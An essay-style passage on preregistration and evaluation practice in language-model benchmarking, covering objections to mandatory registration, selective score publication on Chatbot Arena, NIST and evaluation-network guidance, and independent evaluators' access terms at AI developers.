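A rule that every study of a language model must be registered would be hard to defend, mostly for reasons Socart gives. It would burden exploratory work for no benefit, but if it exempted that work, authors could avoid registering by calling their studies exploratory. Editors couldn't tell whether researchers had run the experiment before registering it, so the rule would weigh most heavily on those who obeyed it. The evidence that plain preregistration changes what researchers report is also too mixed to justify the requirement.

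These objections are much weaker reasons not to preregister when a team wants readers to believe a specific prediction. An honest record is no less informative because other teams might cheat. Even when experiments are cheap and the code is shared, readers can't see a team's earlier attempts. Weak theory is a reason to do more in addition to preregistering, rather than a reason to skip it.

Søgaard and colleagues take a middle position, that registration should be compulsory where errors would have serious consequences. This is sensible for tests whose purpose is known in advance. If a developer plans to cite a test as evidence that its model is safe to release or fit to advise patients, it is reasonable to ask for a plan first. But researchers can't always predict how others will use a result. Vaccaro's minimum requirement for journals and conferences doesn't depend on that prediction, because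 authors would only have to say whether they registered the study and, if they didn't, why.

A rule based on risk would probably exempt the deference study, since a wrong answer about Australia's capital does little harm. But a hospital might later cite the study's result when choosing a chatbot for patients, some of whom will hold mistaken beliefs about their medicines, and by then it would be too late to preregister the study.

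## Why benchmark research has been slow to adopt these practices

Preregistration spread through medicine and psychology while researchers in natural language processing hardly discussed it. In 2021 van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, for the terms "preregister" and "preregistration". They found four papers, of which two only mentioned the practice and two shared a preregistration of their own. The first authors of two of the four papers later co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the count overstates interest outside that small group.

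Supporters of preregistration tried to promote it through workshops at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019 and at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe the NeurIPS workshops as small, with few submissions compared with the main conference, and report that AI venues don't require preregistration. Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had seen no change in practice. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no journal in their field that offered registered reports, and two years later van Miltenburg was still proposing a trial at a single journal.

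Some researchers have chosen to preregister their studies, although the field's incentives mostly favour other work. These studies cover the Turing test, chatbots' descriptions of themselves and automatically designed harnesses.

### What reviewers reward

Most AI research appears at conferences. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell says that conference reviewers dismiss replications and modest extensions of earlier work as "incremental" or lacking novelty, and that either criticism can be enough to get a paper rejected. Researchers who report negative results are also told that their findings aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. This is the account of one researcher, who often disputes other people's claims in print, and it doesn't include rejection rates. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams agree that AI researchers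 seldom publish negative results, but they don't count them either. They do mention a NeurIPS workshop that ran a "debunking challenge" and a yearly Reproducibility Challenge that began in 2018, which both give this kind of work a place outside the main competition for papers.

Reviewers are also short of time. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams report that the number of papers in information and computer science rose 72% between 2019 and 2024, from about 476,000 to 819,000, compared with 20% in psychology. In Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue, the sceptic objects that reviewing plans before the work begins would add to reviewers' workload. Because reviewers are researchers too, the sceptic argues, early review might save computing but not working hours. The advocate answers that commenting on an early draft takes much less time than writing a full paper, and that reviewers who have already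 read the plan will get through the paper faster. This second benefit requires the same people to review both, which is easier for a journal to arrange than for a conference that recruits reviewers for each deadline.

These practices also burden researchers. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite research in which scientists found that preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, though they recommended it overall. Longer projects are riskier in a field where a rival group may publish the same idea within a month.

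A lack of training is probably another reason, though the evidence is indirect. Mitchell says that comparative and developmental psychologists are trained to doubt a hypothesis and design controls to test it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that natural language processing conferences offer tutorials, and that researchers have begun to teach one another statistics and the proper use of human raters, but they would like these efforts to be more systematic. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers use statistical tests. Lack of training could explain this, but so could reviewers not asking for the tests.

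### Models that change or disappear

The dispute over infants and helpful puppets ran from 2007 to 2024, and infants changed little in that time. Researchers who study the best available language model can't count on such stability. On 14 November 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. A version of OpenAI's ChatGPT replaced it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini regained first place the next day. Developers also withdraw models, so the researchers who ran the Turing test lost access to GPT-4.5 before they could try it in longer games.

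A model can change while keeping the same name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two companies may offer the same model with materially different abilities, for instance if one has rounded the weights to save memory. Software faults and configuration changes can also degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in an average score. The Network advises evaluators to compare a small first run with published results and look into any large discrepancy. This check is imperfect because the published score may belong to a version that the public can't use. Chatbot Arena, for example, did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the developer offered to customers.

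Model turnover also makes it easy for developers to answer a bad result by saying that the next model has fixed the problem. This may be true, but it needs a new test to support it. Even if it is true, it doesn't rebut a claim about the older model, which people may still be using.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers decide which results the public sees, and the best-documented case is Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million of these contests and examined 243 models from 42 developers.

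Singh and colleagues found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories in those months.

If a developer picks the highest of several scores, that score will tend to be too high, because it usually reflects luck as well as quality. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

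LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who submits many versions exploits this noise. The intervals extend about 21 points on each side, which implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level on average.

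LMArena estimates a much smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 private tests. Its estimate assumes 3,000 votes for each version, and more votes mean less noise. LMArena also correctly notes that the advantage fades as new users vote on the released model, though this takes time. If the site pools old and new votes and there are twice as many new ones, a 22-point advantage falls to about 7 points.

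Singh and colleagues' own estimate, from a simulation, is less useful. They report in one passage that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, an assumption it calls arbitrary.

LMArena's operators first replied that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the main problem, which was that a company could test dozens of models, release whichever scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished. A researcher who tries 27 prompts and reports only the best one does much the same thing. The operators' better argument is that a developer who tests different versions mostly gains by finding one that really is better, which is what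 a benchmark is for. That justifies releasing the highest-scoring model, but it doesn't justify leaving the other scores unpublished.

Access to the votes and prompts may matter more than luck. When Singh and colleagues increased Arena data from 0% to 70% of a model's training data, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this is weak evidence about the Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge. Singh and colleagues note that scores on the two are 98.6% correlated, but a correlation across existing models doesn't show that a model tuned for one test would gain as much on the other.

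Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models in the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than its commercial rivals. The Arena's operators say that their policy on private testing has been public since March 2024, that any developer may test models privately, and that they helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

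Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. LMArena instead planned to label a score provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. A score would not be labeled if the developer had tested exactly ten versions, although the best of ten identical copies would still gain about 17 points at the same level of noise.

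Outside the Arena, readers often cannot check a score against another party's report. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

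At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the entries. This is a strict standard, since a single omission counts as a failure, and some settings may be available in sources the database doesn't cover. But these caveats don't easily explain the difference between developers and outsiders. When both had reported on the same thing, outsiders filled in 16.6% of these fields and developers filled in none.

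### What institutions now ask for

Under recent guidance, evaluators should consider their purpose before they start, but they are not required to publish a plan. NIST's draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026, is voluntary. According to a comment from Princeton University, its practices begin with defining the evaluation's objectives and later include recording the settings, sharing item-level results and qualifying the final claims. The draft also lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. An evaluator could do all of this without disclosing the objectives until after seeing the results.

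The comment period ended on 31 March, and the International Network was still citing the January draft in July. In August NIST published another draft for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It describes a separate, broader method that an organisation can use to build its own assessment of any kind of AI system around its own objectives.

The International Network goes further in its glossary, which calls preregistration best practice in AI evaluation. Under its definition, researchers document, review and approve their experiments, and even drafts of the report on the results, before they start working with the model. But the definition doesn't mention a public record or a time stamp, so a manager's approval might be enough to meet it. The main text asks evaluators to specify what they are testing, and why, before they develop or run anything.

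The Network's most practical rule is that evaluators should divide their questions into three sets, with a handful for trying things out, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% used only for the final result. This prevents much of the harm that comes from trying many prompts, provided nobody looks at the final set early. But it can leave too few questions for the final test. If the deference team divided its 680 questions this way, it would have 136 to 204 left for that test, and 200 questions give only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 4-point fall. The Network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set matters more.

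*Evaluation Cards* is about reporting evaluations after they have been run. To design the cards, Reuel and colleagues conducted a preregistered review of 52 papers on evaluation practice. The resulting list of good practices includes preregistering the design and running pilots, but the cards leave such decisions to separate preregistration systems and cover only what is likely to appear in published material. All fields are optional because earlier forms that required more work from evaluators were never widely adopted. These limits are probably realistic, but they mean that even a complete card can't show how many versions of a test the evaluator tried first.

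Outside evaluators who work with unreleased models or confidential evidence face different limits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

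These terms mainly govern what readers may learn after the work is done. An agreed scope limits an evaluation in advance, but it isn't a public list of tests or predictions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns an earlier Anthropic report and draws on a version of it with five passages that the public version omits. METR tried to flag wherever its conclusions depended on evidence that readers couldn't see. This is good practice, but readers still have to trust METR's account of that evidence.

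If evaluators published a list of planned tests before they got access, readers could at least tell when a redaction or delay had removed a result. The list would never be complete, because nobody can predict everything an exploratory study will try. OpenAI has described its earlier work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the teams apply their own methods. Evaluators could still register the few tests on which they expect to base a judgement about safety.

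### The case for fast, shared benchmarks

Many benchmark researchers would say that their methods have served the field well. Even Singh and colleagues credit leaderboards with a pivotal role in technological progress, and trace them from early contests in text retrieval and translation to ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. They also think Chatbot Arena filled a gap, because multiple-choice exams had stopped reflecting what people do with chatbots. Common tests plausibly contributed to the progress, though this is hard to prove because computing power and training data were growing at the same time. With a common test, a small group can show that its method beats a famous laboratory's without the two first having to agree on how to measure success.

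The time that controlled studies take is also a serious objection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benchmark takes a week to run, a controlled and preregistered study takes four months, and a model stays on sale for six. A buyer has the benchmark result for nearly all of that time but the study for only the last two months. A developer who has to choose between two training methods every week can't wait for the study. The sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue adds that experiments in this field are easy to run and give feedback much faster than clinical trials, so researchers can find and correct mistakes by trying again.

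The short life of commercial models is a good reason not to demand a registered report on each one, since review may take longer than the model lasts. It is a much weaker objection to control conditions. In the deference study, most of the work goes into writing 680 questions. Adding the neighbour's opinion takes a little more writing and 680 more requests, and the registration is a single form. If the questions haven't reached the next model's training data, the team can repeat the experiment on it with another 1,360 requests, which costs little more than a benchmark. The team can also post its paper before review, and Van Miltenburg and colleagues observe that their field was ahead of others in doing so.

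The argument also leaves out the harm a poor benchmark does to people who rely on it, such as anyone who chose a model by its score on SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI abandoned both.
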